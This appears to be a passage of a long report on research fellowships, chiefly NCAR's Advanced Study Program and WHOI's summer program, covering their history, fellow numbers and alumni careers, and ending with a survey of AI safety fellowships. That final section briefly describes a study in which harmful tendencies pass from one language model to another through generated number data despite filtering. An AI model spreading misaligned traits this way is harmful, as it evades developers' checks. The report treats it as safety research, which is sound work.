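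The programs differed more after the lectures. George Veronis, one of the WHOI program's founders, said in WHOI's *Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Program Receives AGU Award* that the aim was for students to "learn by doing research rather than by taking courses." He thought this was the hardest transition for graduate students. Each student, called a fellow, chooses a project and works on it with one or more staff members. WHOI strongly encourages projects outside the fellow's previous experience. The fellows present their results in the last week, and many projects later become part of a thesis or journal article.

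Even a whole summer is short for this. Willem Malkus, who edited the 1966 notes, wrote that most of the fellows felt they could have produced a far more complete paper with "just a few more weeks." The program also needs many senior scientists. In 1966 Woods Hole had more than two per fellow, though not all stayed for the summer, while NCAR had just over one lecturer per student. NCAR would have needed many more supervisors to offer its 15 students the same experience.

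For its 2025 program, Woods Hole offered up to ten graduate students $8,430 each for ten weeks of full-time work, plus an allowance for travel within the United States (WHOI 2024). NSF paid for the program in 1966. Like NCAR's colloquium, it has since become shorter, though by much less. WHOI's *GFD Fellowship Program* now lists its length as eight weeks, with the main lectures in the first week and the research project afterward.

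The senior scientists at Woods Hole also came back year after year. They worked with the fellows in a small cottage, talked over problems on its porch, and played softball with them. This built close relationships, but Malkus and Veronis ran the program for decades, and it gained a reputation for belonging to a closed group. John Whitehead, a WHOI oceanographer who joined the steering committee in 1976, writes in *Historical memories of the GFD Program* that many people who attended and tried to help also felt it was closed.

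In the early 1980s the committee was still made up almost entirely of founders. Younger members tried to introduce new subjects, including geology and biology, which some of the founders thought were too far from the program's own. Veronis opened one planning meeting by suggesting that they quit. Most of the others argued against it, and he later admitted he was relieved.

The committee gradually added members, but they were still supposed to come every year. Neil Balmforth, a former fellow, suggested replacing the committee with a larger faculty. Up to 25 scientists could join, and each had to promise only one full summer every five years. Whitehead says complaints about an inner circle then disappeared. He thinks the new system worked because enough people by then knew how the program operated, and he credits the founders with keeping it stable until that point.

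NCAR's colloquium was less likely to develop this problem because its topic changed every year, and different topics needed different lecturers. But its students were also less likely to join a group that would meet again the following summer.

### Visits for graduate students and professors today

NCAR's Graduate Student Visitor Program lets staff bring in graduate students for 3 to 12 months to collaborate on the students' thesis research. Students need their advisors' endorsement.

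The visit is long enough for a student to learn to use one of NCAR's models or data sets, get results and perhaps write a thesis chapter. Unlike a colloquium student, the visitor needs an NCAR scientist who wants to work on the same problem. A student who already has a suitable project can therefore get much more out of the visit, while someone still looking for a topic may be better off at a colloquium.

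Professors can visit NCAR for one to three months through the Faculty Fellowship Program. According to NCAR's *Faculty Fellowship Program*, the fellowship is open to faculty at all career stages from US colleges and universities. It pays for travel to and from Boulder and gives visitors $7,500 a month for living expenses, up to $22,500. Applications for 2027 closed on October 8, 2026.

The living allowance follows the principle of 1961 quite closely. NCAR pays it to cover the cost of keeping two homes, and visitors must sign an affidavit that they still have their usual home. The fellowship does not include a salary. That should not matter to professors whose universities keep paying them, but many American professors are paid for only nine months of the year and depend on grants in the summer. If their grants don't cover work done in Boulder, a visit could still cost them money.

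Applicants must find a host at NCAR, who submits a statement confirming that the necessary space and resources are available. NCAR judges their qualifications, their reasons for needing to come, and how well the proposed work fits its priorities. Applicants must also share a skill with NCAR staff and explain in advance how they will do it. This gives NCAR something in return even if the research fails.

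In one month a professor can work through a specific problem or learn to use a new instrument or model. Three months leaves time to try an idea, discard it and begin another, or to draft a joint paper or grant proposal. NCAR hopes visits will lead to new collaborations. But nobody can receive the fellowship twice, so the visitor and host need other funding to keep working together in person.

### The Climate and Global Change fellowships

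UCAR also manages the Climate and Global Change fellowships, a large postdoctoral program that is easy to confuse with ASP. J. Michael Hall founded the program in 1990 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency. NOAA's field programs were about to produce large amounts of data, and Hall wanted more new PhDs to enter climate research.

UCAR employs these fellows and pays their salaries, benefits, and allowances for moving, travel and publications. They do not have to work in Boulder. Each has a host scientist at a US university, research institution or federal agency, according to UCAR's *Climate & Global Change (C&GC) Postdoctoral Program*. The host provides mentoring, an office and a computer, and covers any unusual research costs.

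Fellows can therefore work with the most suitable scientist anywhere in the country. Universities also gain a researcher whose salary they don't have to pay. But the fellows are scattered, so they miss the daily contact with each other that ASP fellows get by working at one center.

The program has had 275 fellows. It had 230 by 2018, an average of about eight a year, which is close to the number ASP now appoints. NCAR would qualify as a host because it is a research institution, but a count of the people NCAR trained should include only the fellows who worked there.

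## Did the programs bring physicists and mathematicians into atmospheric science?

The founders of the Advanced Study Program wanted it to attract people from other sciences as well as new meteorologists. NCAR worked with many physicists, mathematicians and astronomers in the 1960s, but there is little evidence that the fellowships turned many of them into atmospheric scientists. The people who left the fullest records mostly came as staff or advisers, and some had started studying the atmosphere before they had any involvement with NCAR.

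### Counting the fellows

Measuring how well ASP brought physicists and mathematicians into atmospheric science would require knowing what each fellow had studied before coming to Boulder and what they were working on several years after leaving. Hallgren gives the number of early appointments but not the fellows' subjects. UCAR's anniversary account mentions more than 500 alumni but doesn't divide them by field.

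NCAR may still have the information on paper. Its archive holds a draft of the *Annual report advanced study program* (1964) and a report on ASP that NCAR (1966) prepared for the university scientists' evaluation committee. The committee had put the fellowships last on its list in 1965 but evidently asked about them soon afterward. The archive also has a file on visitors, *Summer Visitors/ Students*, which covers 1964 to 1966. NCAR made only about 18 fellowship appointments in the first three rounds, so anyone who found the names could look up the dissertations fairly quickly.

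Even a good roster might not show which fellows came from physics or mathematics. For the separate Climate and Global Change fellowships, UCAR published a list from the early 1990s with each fellow's research topic, host and PhD institution. Duane Waliser's institution, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, gives a fair idea of his training, but Richard Seager's, Columbia University, does not.

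Other members of ASP are also easy to mistake for fellows. William Swinbank was in ASP in 1969, when NCAR chose him to direct the National Hail Research Experiment, a large field project on hailstorms. NCAR is unlikely to have given that job to a new PhD, so he was probably in ASP as a senior scientist.

Without a count, the evidence consists of individual careers, which mostly come from oral histories.

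### Fellows from other fields

Thompson was well suited to recruiting physicists. *Philip D. Thompson papers*, a catalog record from the American Institute of Physics, describes him as both a meteorologist and a physicist. He worked on turbulence and on predicting the weather by computer, had directed a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1946–47, and corresponded with von Neumann. NCAR & UCAR News credits him with attracting many outstanding researchers to join or visit NCAR. ASP's first summer colloquium was on convection, a subject that meteorologists shared with physicists who studied stars.

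The clearest example of a fellow from another field is the chemical engineer who studied sea spray, but Davis described that case in 2014, half a century after the first appointments. It counts as a lasting change of field only if the engineer kept working on the atmosphere.

Stephen Schneider, who became a well-known climate scientist, is a less certain case. NCAR Archives' *Schneider, Stephen H., 2002-01-10* (2002) summarizes an interview of about ten hours that Robert Chervin conducted with him in 2002. The summary begins with his early interest in science, engineering and astronomy, then covers his years at Columbia University, the Study of Man's Impact on Climate, and his arrival at NCAR. If this order is chronological, as it seems to be, he was already involved in climate research when he arrived at NCAR.

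NCAR may have influenced what kind of climate scientist he became. The interview covers Thompson, Kellogg and the climate modeler Warren Washington, as well as a move toward earth system science, which treats the air, oceans, land and living things as parts of one system. It later covers the journal *Climatic Change* and the first World Climate Conference in Geneva. He already cared about climate and might well have entered the field without NCAR, but he would have had trouble finding such varied colleagues in an ordinary university department.

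The two published summaries leave some doubt about Schneider's connection with ASP. AIP's *Oral history interview with Stephen Schneider* (2002) refers to a tenure involving the Astronomical Society of the Pacific, probably a cataloger's mistake for the Advanced Study Program, which has the same initials. If so, Schneider held some post in ASP, but he may not have been a fellow, since "tenure" suggests that he helped run it.

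### Physicists and mathematicians as advisers

Cecil "Chuck" Leith made a much larger change of subject. He finished a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Berkeley in 1943 and went straight to work at Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory (Michael, 1994, *An Interview with Chuck Leith*). His career spanned physics, mathematics and climate modeling, according to AIP's *Oral history interview with Cecil E. "Chuck" Leith* (1997), which also covers simulations of thermonuclear explosions.

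Simulating a bomb is good preparation for simulating the weather. A computer model of the atmosphere divides the air into boxes and stores the wind, temperature and pressure in each one. The laws of motion and heat determine how fast each quantity is changing. The computer multiplies that rate by a short time step, adds the result to the old value, and repeats this many times. For example, if a box is warming by 0.3°C an hour, a ten-minute step adds 0.05°C.

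A simulation of an explosion, like one of the weather, advances in small time steps, though it covers only a tiny fraction of a second. In both, the programmer has to choose steps short enough to keep small errors from growing until they ruin the result. Someone with this skill still has to learn how sunlight, water vapor and the Earth's rotation affect the air, but already knows a part of modeling that few meteorologists knew in the 1950s.

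Leith had changed fields before NCAR's fellowships existed, though NCAR may have contributed to his later work. He built one of the first global models to use the primitive equations, a relatively complete form of the laws that govern the motion of the air. Hamilton (2020), in *At the dawn of global climate modeling*, dates these first models to the late 1950s and early 1960s, and calls Leith's project "rather idiosyncratic." ASP appointed its first fellows in 1964. In the spring of that year, Leith was still at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory when he became chairman of a new panel advising NCAR's new computing facility.

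At that point Leith had more to teach NCAR than to learn from it. In the fall of 1963 a subcommittee of the President's Science Advisory Committee had concluded that NCAR's computing expertise was too undeveloped to justify a large computer for its own staff. NCAR could justify one only if outside scientists used it too. The advisory panel gave NCAR access to people with the computing experience it lacked. Besides Leith, the six members included Arthur Cox from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, and Eugene Isaacson from the Courant Institute, a mathematics institute in New York.

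Leith's laboratory had helped NCAR choose a computer before. Sidney Fernbach, who worked there, and his co-authors recommended the Control Data 6600 for NCAR in a 1962 report. They expected it to be about five times as fast as IBM's STRETCH computer at two-thirds of the price. NCAR installed one in May 1966.

This kind of help took little time. A mathematician could advise NCAR on a computer at a few meetings a year, without leaving a good job or learning much meteorology, and NCAR's own staff could then do the atmospheric research. In *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs*, Edwards counts NCAR among the three major groups that began building global models in the 1960s. Washington helped start NCAR's model in 1964 as a member of its staff, and he discusses both Leith and the Courant Institute in his AIP oral history. Some of the physicists' and mathematicians' knowledge probably reached NCAR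 through contacts like these.

In 1959 UCAR's trustees also tried to recruit a physicist as director. Their first choice was James Van Allen of the University of Iowa, who had recently discovered the belts of radiation around the Earth. He seemed interested at first but withdrew that November. That year he was also the annual scientific visitor at the High Altitude Observatory, the solar research group in Boulder that later joined NCAR. Other distinguished visitors reviewed the observatory's work, including the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar in 1960. These visitors already studied the Sun, the stars or space, and they went home afterward, so a long list of eminent physicists who visited Boulder would be weak evidence that anybody changed fields.

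### The solar astronomers

The merger with the High Altitude Observatory at the end of 1961 brought in more physical scientists at once than ASP could have recruited in a year. About 14 of the observatory's roughly 58 employees were scientists with PhDs. The planners had wanted about 54 scientists from outside meteorology, and the merger supplied about a quarter of that number if astronomers count.

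But the merger did not require the scientists to change their subject. One of NCAR's four areas of research was the relationship between the Earth's atmosphere and events in space, and the observatory continued to study the Sun. Whether these scientists count as recruits to atmospheric science depends on how broadly one defines the field.

The career of Roberts, who ran the observatory before he became NCAR's director, shows how solar research could lead toward the weather. He arrived at Harvard in 1939 as a graduate student in astronomy. The following year he took a coronagraph to Climax, high in the Colorado mountains. A coronagraph covers the bright disk of the Sun so that observers can see the corona, its faint outer atmosphere. Roberts concluded that changes in the corona were correlated with changes in the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the Earth's upper atmosphere. Changes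 in the ionosphere disturbed long-distance radio, so his observations were useful during the war.

By the end of the 1950s, before NCAR was founded, the observatory's scientists were also looking for effects on weather, much closer to the ground. They wanted to know whether an increase in charged particles from the Sun strengthened low-pressure troughs about nine kilometers up.

The observatory's staff had also started to teach students in the University of Colorado's Department of Astro-Geophysics, which held its first classes in fall 1957 and had about 20 graduate students by 1960. This was a substantial group by the standards of meteorology, although some of the students no doubt became astronomers. The department and the observatory later cosponsored several of ASP's summer colloquia.

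Some of the observatory's staff had worried that astronomy would get lost in the merger. Making the observatory a separate division reassured most of them, but it also made the solar scientists and meteorologists less likely to meet and learn from each other. The original idea was to put scientists from many disciplines under one roof. But budget cuts shrank NCAR's new main laboratory, so the observatory's staff stayed on the university campus when the rest of NCAR moved in during the fall of 1966.

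John Firor, who had directed the observatory since 1961, became director of all of NCAR in May 1968. The search committee had discussed how important it was for the director to be a meteorologist. It was evidently not essential, since NCAR's first two directors both came from solar research.

### The complaint of 1968

In October 1968 a committee of university scientists told UCAR's members that all of NCAR's groups needed to pay more attention to the whole atmosphere and to the meteorological side of their work. It also wanted some of NCAR's programs to bring in synoptic meteorologists, who compare observations made at the same time across a wide area to work out how weather systems form and move.

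A center that recruits physicists can easily end up with work that is correct but of little use for understanding real weather. For example, a physicist might calculate how quickly droplets merge in still air, but in a thunderstorm strong currents carry the droplets up and down and dry air mixes in from the sides. A synoptic meteorologist may not be able to do the calculation, but knows what conditions storms form in and which of those conditions are common enough to matter.

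NCAR's way of choosing research probably contributed to the laboratory's narrow focus. At the end of 1962, its Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences was strongest in atmospheric chemistry and physical meteorology, which covers subjects such as the growth of cloud droplets. NCAR did not consider this a serious imbalance, because the programs had grown out of its scientists' interests. Letting scientists follow their interests is an attractive way to recruit good people from other fields, since they can continue with problems they already understand, but it makes nobody responsible for working out how the projects fit together. In 1967 NCAR grouped much of the laboratory's work into two departments to help it develop joint objectives, but a year later the committee still found the focus too narrow.

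However, the committee did not single out ASP or blame people from other sciences. It had reviewed a third of each division that year, and its advice applied to every group. Meteorologists can also lose sight of the whole atmosphere after years of work on a narrow topic such as hailstones. University scientists also wanted more of some kinds of physics. In 1966 their previous committee had asked NCAR to start a vigorous program in aeronomy, the physics and chemistry of the upper atmosphere, and to give it high priority.

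The 1968 committee also said that the High Altitude Observatory's structure and its place within NCAR needed immediate attention, which fits the idea that separation was part of the problem. NCAR gained new skills by recruiting physicists, but it still had to get them to work with meteorologists.

NCAR's budget made the problem hard to fix. In 1969–70 the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences could not afford any major new programs, so new synoptic meteorologists would have had to join existing groups or replace other staff. Fellowships involved a similar choice, because a post given to a physicist could not go to a new meteorologist, and in 1964 there were only three posts. The physicist would also spend part of a one-year appointment learning the basics. NCAR could expect to gain a lot if that person stayed in the field for thirty years, but little if they went back to physics the next summer.

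### Why success stories overstate the rate

Oral histories are a biased sample of the people who came to NCAR. Schneider's interview belongs to an American Meteorological Society project on the history of the atmospheric sciences. NOAA's *Stephen H. Schneider* (2002) says the project is especially rich in interviews with scientists who launched innovative research after the war. The project would be unlikely to interview a physicist who spent a year in Boulder, disliked the subject and returned to physics.

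Suppose 30 physicists came to NCAR, ten stayed in atmospheric science, and three of those ten became famous. If historians interviewed only the famous ones, all three would have stayed in the field, although only a third of the 30 did.

NCAR would not deserve credit for all ten either. Leith built his model before ASP had any fellows, and Roberts's observatory was studying the Sun's effect on weather before NCAR existed. People who apply to an atmospheric research center are usually interested in the atmosphere already, and some would have entered the field without NCAR.

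At ten appointments a year, ASP would have had 100 fellows in a decade. If a third came from other fields, half of those stayed, and half of those who stayed would not have changed fields without the fellowship, ASP would have added about eight scientists to atmospheric science. With much more generous shares of 50%, 80% and 80%, it would have added 32.

The shares are guesses, but even 32 is well short of what universities said they needed. According to Hallgren, they told the University Committee in 1958 that they would need 100 to 125 additional professionals in the longer term. ASP would have had to be several times larger to close that gap by converting physicists. It could still have been worthwhile, because one person with a new method can improve the work of many colleagues, including those who had always been meteorologists.

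Success stories can also leave out people who did change fields. A mathematician who came as a fellow and then spent a quiet career improving forecasts at a government laboratory would count as a success for ASP, but few historians would think to interview them. NCAR may therefore have converted more people than the well-known cases suggest, even though the proportion of participants who stayed would be smaller than those cases imply.

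## How many people were trained, and what became of them?

By 2014, its 50th year, ASP had appointed more than 500 postdoctoral fellows. For the anniversary, UCAR wrote that more than 500 alumni "now occupy prominent positions within the atmospheric sciences community." That can't be literally true, because many of them would have retired. A fellow who arrived in 1964 at age 28 would have been 78 by then. If NCAR appointed ten fellows a year and they worked for 35 years afterward, only about 350 could still have been working.

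UCAR probably attached the claim about prominence to the total number of fellows. The same article opens more cautiously, referring to hundreds of young scientists, "many" of whom had become leaders. Later descriptions also distinguish the total from those who became prominent. NCAR's *Postdoctoral Fellows Handbook* (2022) says that the program has sponsored more than 500 scientists and that many of them hold prominent positions at universities or at NCAR. NSF NCAR's *Vital, integrated research in Earth system science*, the 2026 call for applications, raises the total to more than 600 and still says "many."

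"Many" is believable, but it could mean 50 people or 400. The number also depends on what counts as prominent. Almost any definition would include a department head, but some might exclude a respected forecaster at an insurance company.

### How the numbers add up

The totals fit the yearly intake NCAR has disclosed. NCAR made about 18 appointments in the first three rounds, so it needed slightly more than ten a year after that to reach 500 by 2014. Another eight to ten a year would have brought the total to between 564 and 580 in 2022 and roughly 600 in 2026, when NCAR was using the higher figure.

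With ten new fellows a year on two-year terms, NCAR has about twenty in Boulder at any time, or slightly fewer because some leave early. The same intake on the one-year terms of the 1960s would have meant about ten, so the longer term roughly doubled the number of salaries NCAR had to pay without increasing the number of people it trained. NCAR could have used twenty places to train twenty new people a year for one year each, but it chose the longer term, which probably suited fellows who were changing subjects.

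The 500 also leaves out everyone who came to ASP for a shorter time. The colloquia whose size is known had between 15 and about 25 students. If that range is typical and ASP held about 45 colloquia by 2014, they reached roughly 700 to 1,100 students. More people probably attended the colloquia than held fellowships, but ASP invested much less in each of them, with six weeks of lectures compared to two years of salary for a fellow.

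### ASP's share of new PhDs

Ten fellows a year was a lot for atmospheric science in the 1960s, but it isn't now. The National Science Foundation's *Atmospheric sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient* gives the number of new US doctorates in the field for each year from 1966 to 2006. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* has three categories that cover atmospheric science, which total 273 for 2024.

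| Year | New US doctorates in atmospheric science | New ASP fellows | Fellows per 100 doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 34 | 10 | 29 |
| 1970 | 55 | About 10 | 18 |
| 1980 | 90 | About 10 | 11 |
| 2006 | 147 | About 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 273 | About 8 | 3 |

The figures of about 10 are the long-run average, not the actual intake in those years. From 1966 to 2006, American universities awarded 3,819 doctorates in atmospheric science and ASP appointed about 400 fellows, or roughly one fellow for every ten doctorates.

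These ratios are upper limits on the share of American atmospheric scientists who became fellows, because some fellows had PhDs in physics, chemistry or engineering, and others may have come from foreign universities. If a third of the ten fellows appointed in 1966 came from other sciences, ASP took about 20% of that year's new atmospheric scientists, not 29%.

The share fell mostly because the field grew. There were eight times as many doctorates in 2024 as in 1966, while ASP's intake stayed at about ten and then shrank a little. Part of the recent increase may come from new degree categories that the statisticians adopted in 2021, and they warn that older figures may not be comparable. But most of the growth is probably real, because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, which follows broader fields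 over time, shows combined doctorates in ocean, marine and atmospheric sciences rising from 315 in 2004 to 621 in 2024.

A program that has room for more than a quarter of a field's new PhDs and picks the most promising applicants will almost inevitably choose a good number of the field's future leaders. A list of eminent scientists who were fellows around 1970, when ASP was that large, would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the fellowship made them eminent. An equally long list from the 2010s would be more surprising, but still not proof, because NCAR had become much more selective.

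The universities reached the old target of 50 to 60 doctorates a year in 1970. ASP had appointed only about 50 fellows by then, and it could not have added to the number of doctorates directly because all of its fellows already had PhDs.

### Where former fellows work

*Improving Postdoctoral Training Programs through Alumni Perspectives and Experiences* (Haacker, Vara and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, covers former ASP fellows' career aspirations, job satisfaction, experiences with mentoring, and attitudes toward diversity and inclusion at work. About half work in academia. Changing jobs has become more common, as have careers outside academia.

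Half is ordinary for people who have done a postdoc in the physical sciences. The Council of Graduate Schools (2023), an association of universities, reported on a 2020 survey that included 304 people in physical and earth sciences who had held university postdocs. Of these, 61% worked at universities (43% as faculty and 18% in other jobs), about 24% in the private sector, 9% in government and 6% at nonprofits.

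ASP fellows might fall below 61%, because the council also found that people who did postdocs outside universities were more likely to end up in jobs outside academia. Berkeley Lab (2021), a national laboratory in California, is a closer comparison to NCAR. It looked for the postdocs who had worked there from 2015 to April 2020. About 34% were at academic institutions, 37% at companies and 22% in government. Only 53% of those in academia were faculty, or 18% of the whole group.

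Compared with Berkeley Lab, ASP sends a lot of people to universities. But Berkeley Lab counted people who had left within the previous few years, some of whom may have become professors later. The lab is also close to many technology companies, and more than half of its former postdocs stayed in California. ASP's alumni include people who started work in the 1970s and 1980s, when academic jobs may have been easier to get. If more recent fellows are leaving academia, the share of them at universities could be well below half.

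The result also depends on how academia is defined. Universities run NCAR, so former fellows who stayed there, such as Hayden, could reasonably be counted as inside or outside academia. Reclassifying even a few dozen people would change the result noticeably in a group of about 600.

A figure of one half would not have surprised NCAR's founders, because universities employed about half of the field's PhDs in 1958. The founders wanted more researchers at universities, but they also wanted more researchers overall, and a former fellow who does research at a government laboratory serves that second aim as well as one at a university does.

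The increase in careers outside academia is harder to explain. One possible reason is competition for faculty jobs. Annual doctorates tripled between 1980 and 2024, by the available counts, so unless faculty openings also tripled, a smaller share of new PhDs could get one. Companies may also have started to offer better jobs to people who can work with weather models and large data sets. Knowing what careers fellows wanted when they arrived at NCAR would help show whether they were settling for second choices or taking better offers, especially if they were asked at the time rather than years later.

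The increase in job changes needs a similar comparison. Older alumni have had more years to change jobs, so a simple count of jobs would make them look less settled than recent fellows. It would be fairer to count job changes in the first ten years after leaving NCAR.

### Mentoring and support at work

Haacker and colleagues report that former fellows are actively engaged in mentoring. This is a good sign for a training program, because fellows who advise students pass on some of what NCAR taught. But mentoring is also normal in such careers, and most professors and senior researchers have to do some whether or not they held a fellowship. In a 2024 survey of former fellows of the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, about 85% spent time advising students and fellows (*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*).

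In the cancer survey, about 69% of alumni also said the fellowship was at least very beneficial to their networking skills, but only 46% said the same of their mentoring skills. Nearly everyone mentored somebody, so many had evidently learned to do it elsewhere or thought they already knew how. Asking what the fellowship contributed is more useful than asking whether alumni mentor, although people often find it hard to judge where they learned a skill twenty years ago.

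The ASP study found that women felt less supported than men by their employers, both in their career growth and in service activities such as mentoring. Women also took part in a wider range of diversity activities, and more often mentored for altruistic reasons than because their position required it. These findings may be connected, because if mentoring is not part of someone's job, a manager may give them no time for it and ignore it when deciding on promotions. Women who do more of this work could then reasonably feel unsupported.

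Age could also explain part of the difference. According to the National Science Foundation, women received only 44 of the 941 US doctorates in atmospheric science from 1966 to 1980, or about 5%, and about 26% from 1997 to 2006. If ASP appointed women in the same proportions, about seven of its first 150 fellows were women, as were about 26 of the 100 it appointed in the later decade. Male alumni are therefore more likely than female alumni to be retired or near the end of their careers, with secure positions and perhaps kinder memories of their employers. Comparing men and women who left NCAR at about the same time would test this explanation.

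The early groups included so few women that this comparison would work only for recent decades. If the gap remained among people of the same age, it would suggest a problem with employers, which NCAR could only partly address. It could, for example, teach fellows to negotiate for time and recognition when they take on service work. It could also keep supporting them after they leave, as Hayden said Hagan had done.

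### What fellows need to learn

Haacker and colleagues concluded that future postdocs in the geosciences will need research and teaching skills as well as training in leadership, grant writing, project management, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Apart from the last, the additional skills are mostly those needed to run a research group or project, and many are as useful at a company as at a university.

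The list overlaps with the National Postdoctoral Association's recommended skills, which, as *Career Development for Geosciences Postdoctoral Researchers* notes, already included leadership, teamwork, mentoring and grant writing, along with negotiation and talking to the media. In 2016 NCAR helped run a workshop on such skills for NSF-funded geosciences postdocs from around the country.

NCAR was teaching some of this to its fellows before the alumni study came out. By 2022 ASP held monthly workshops for postdocs and graduate students, and the suggested topics included applying for academic jobs and turning an academic CV into a résumé for companies. Each fellow also wrote a development plan and discussed it with the program's director within three months of arriving. They met again toward the end of the second year to discuss the fellow's next job.

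Practice in grant writing was more limited. NCAR generally did not let postdocs be the principal investigator, the person who leads a project and answers to the funding agency. They could join a proposal with a member of NCAR's staff or apply for awards open only to postdocs. The rule makes sense for NCAR, because a fellow with a two-year limit could easily leave before the money arrived. But a new professor has to lead proposals almost immediately. Fellows would learn more if they could write most of a proposal themselves, even if a staff scientist had to sign it.

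Alumni are good judges of which skills they use at work, but less reliable on whether a course would have taught them those skills. Somebody who struggled to manage a research group for ten years may wish they had taken management training at 30, but might have ignored it then because publishing papers seemed more urgent. Time is also short in a two-year fellowship, and a fellow who spends one day a week on professional training loses about ten weeks of research a year.

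### Who is missing from an alumni survey

A survey can describe the jobs and opinions only of the alumni who answer it, so the program has to guess about the rest. People who left science are harder to find, and both they and those who disliked their time in Boulder have less reason to reply. Former fellows at universities are easy to contact because their departments publish their email addresses, and many still work with people at NCAR.

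Suppose 40% of alumni work in academia. If 60% of the academics answer a survey but only 40% of everyone else does, academics will make up half of the replies. The survey would overstate the academic share by ten percentage points, even if everyone answered truthfully.

A high response rate limits this problem. The cancer program got replies from 189 of 261 alumni, or 72%. If half of those who replied to such a survey worked in academia, the true share could be from 36%, if none of the missing people did, to 64%, if all of them did. Berkeley Lab found career information for 95% of the postdocs it was looking for, over a thousand people, so the share in academia must be between about 32% and 37%.

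Tracing people's jobs in this way is much better than waiting for replies when the question is as simple as where they work, though it can't measure their satisfaction or what they thought of their mentors. NCAR has only about 600 former fellows to trace, and most of them have published scientific papers.

Three of the seven people who wrote the ASP study, Rebecca Haacker, Scott Landolt and Scott Briggs, were on the program's staff in 2022, and a fourth, Chris Davis, had been its director. They knew the program well and probably had the best available contact details for alumni. But former fellows may be reluctant to criticize a program to people they know, particularly if they still collaborate with NCAR or want a reference. This reluctance is less likely to have affected the finding about women's employers, because that complaint wasn't about the program.

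### A comparison with rejected applicants

Even if every former fellow replied, the results would not show how their careers would have gone without ASP. An earlier study of the cancer program, which trains postdocs at the institute for three to four years, was better suited to that question. In *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 119 of the program's alumni online, along with 85 people who had applied and not got in. Everyone in the analysis had finished a postdoc between 1987 and 2011 and had a job at the time of the survey. The main question was how many were working on cancer prevention.

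Rejected applicants are a useful comparison because, like the fellows, they were interested in cancer prevention and willing to spend several years on it. A difference in the two groups' later work is therefore less likely to come from interest alone. The groups still differ in other ways, since the program tried to choose the better candidates.

The two groups are also fairly small. If half of each group worked in prevention, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. A study of this size can detect a large effect but could miss a moderate one.

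The rejected applicants in the study had all completed postdocs elsewhere, so the study compares this fellowship with other postdocs and leaves out people who gave up on research after being turned down. If a fellowship's main benefit is to keep such people in the field, a study like this will underestimate that benefit. The omission would be serious for a field that is short of researchers, as meteorology was in 1964.

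The cancer study also rightly covered what people worked on, because the split between academia and other sectors does not measure whether ASP did what it was set up to do. A count of academics would include a physicist who came to Boulder for a year and then became a professor of nuclear physics, but leave out a researcher at a private weather company, even though only the researcher stayed in atmospheric science.

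NCAR could make a similar comparison with its own rejected applicants, and those from a single year would probably outnumber the 85 in the cancer study. Many would have little reason to answer a survey from a program that had rejected them, but NCAR could trace their jobs and publications instead. To identify them, it would need to have kept their applications.

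## How do AI safety fellowships and residencies work, and what are their results?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Alignment researchers try to give systems the right goals. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and AI control researchers study how to use a model safely even if nobody can be sure of its goals. The wider field also includes work on laws, company policies and international agreements.

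Fellows at the AI company Anthropic, for example, studied an effect called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Anthropic reports that harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after strict filtering, but only when both models shared a base model. A few people with access to models can do an experiment like this in months, without a research aircraft or decades of measurements. Short fellowships are therefore more practical in AI safety than in many sciences.

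### Five programs in 2026

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is probably the best-known of these fellowships. It began as a part-time project by Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Its mentors come from AI companies, nonprofits and other organizations, and each leads a "stream" of related projects. The Anthropic Fellows Program assigns fellows to Anthropic researchers. The Astra Fellowship takes place at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, California, that hosts several safety organizations. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs puts people into small teams to write a paper.

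The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship recruits from other sciences and the humanities. The organization now calls itself PrincInt but has kept the old name for the fellowship.

| Program | Length | Pay | Scale | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then usually an extension | $19,200, plus housing and meals | About 120 fellows per round | Mainly Berkeley and London |
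| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Berkeley and London |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Over 25 mentors in one of its two streams | Berkeley |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and flights | Teams of 3 or 4 | London |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, plus housing | About 20 fellows | Cape Town, previously London |

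Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, twice that of Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* and more than five times what PIBBSS pays. An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, while a first-year NCAR fellow earns $82,650 in twelve. AI safety programs have to compete with technology companies for people who can program. They also pay for computing. Anthropic and Astra each budget about $15,000 a month for every fellow who runs experiments, which is more than Astra's stipend and slightly less than Anthropic's.

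None of the five programs requires a PhD, although PIBBSS is mainly for people who have one or are working on one. LASR's participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google, and have included chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety. Anthropic's main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

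The programs differ more in who chooses the research. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor. LASR's participants spend their first week comparing a handful of proposed projects and then state their preferences, and staff assign them to teams. PIBBSS applicants don't need a project in advance, but during the interviews they work out one that connects AI safety to the subject they already know. A neuroscientist can therefore build on their expertise at PIBBSS but would mostly be learning a new field at LASR.

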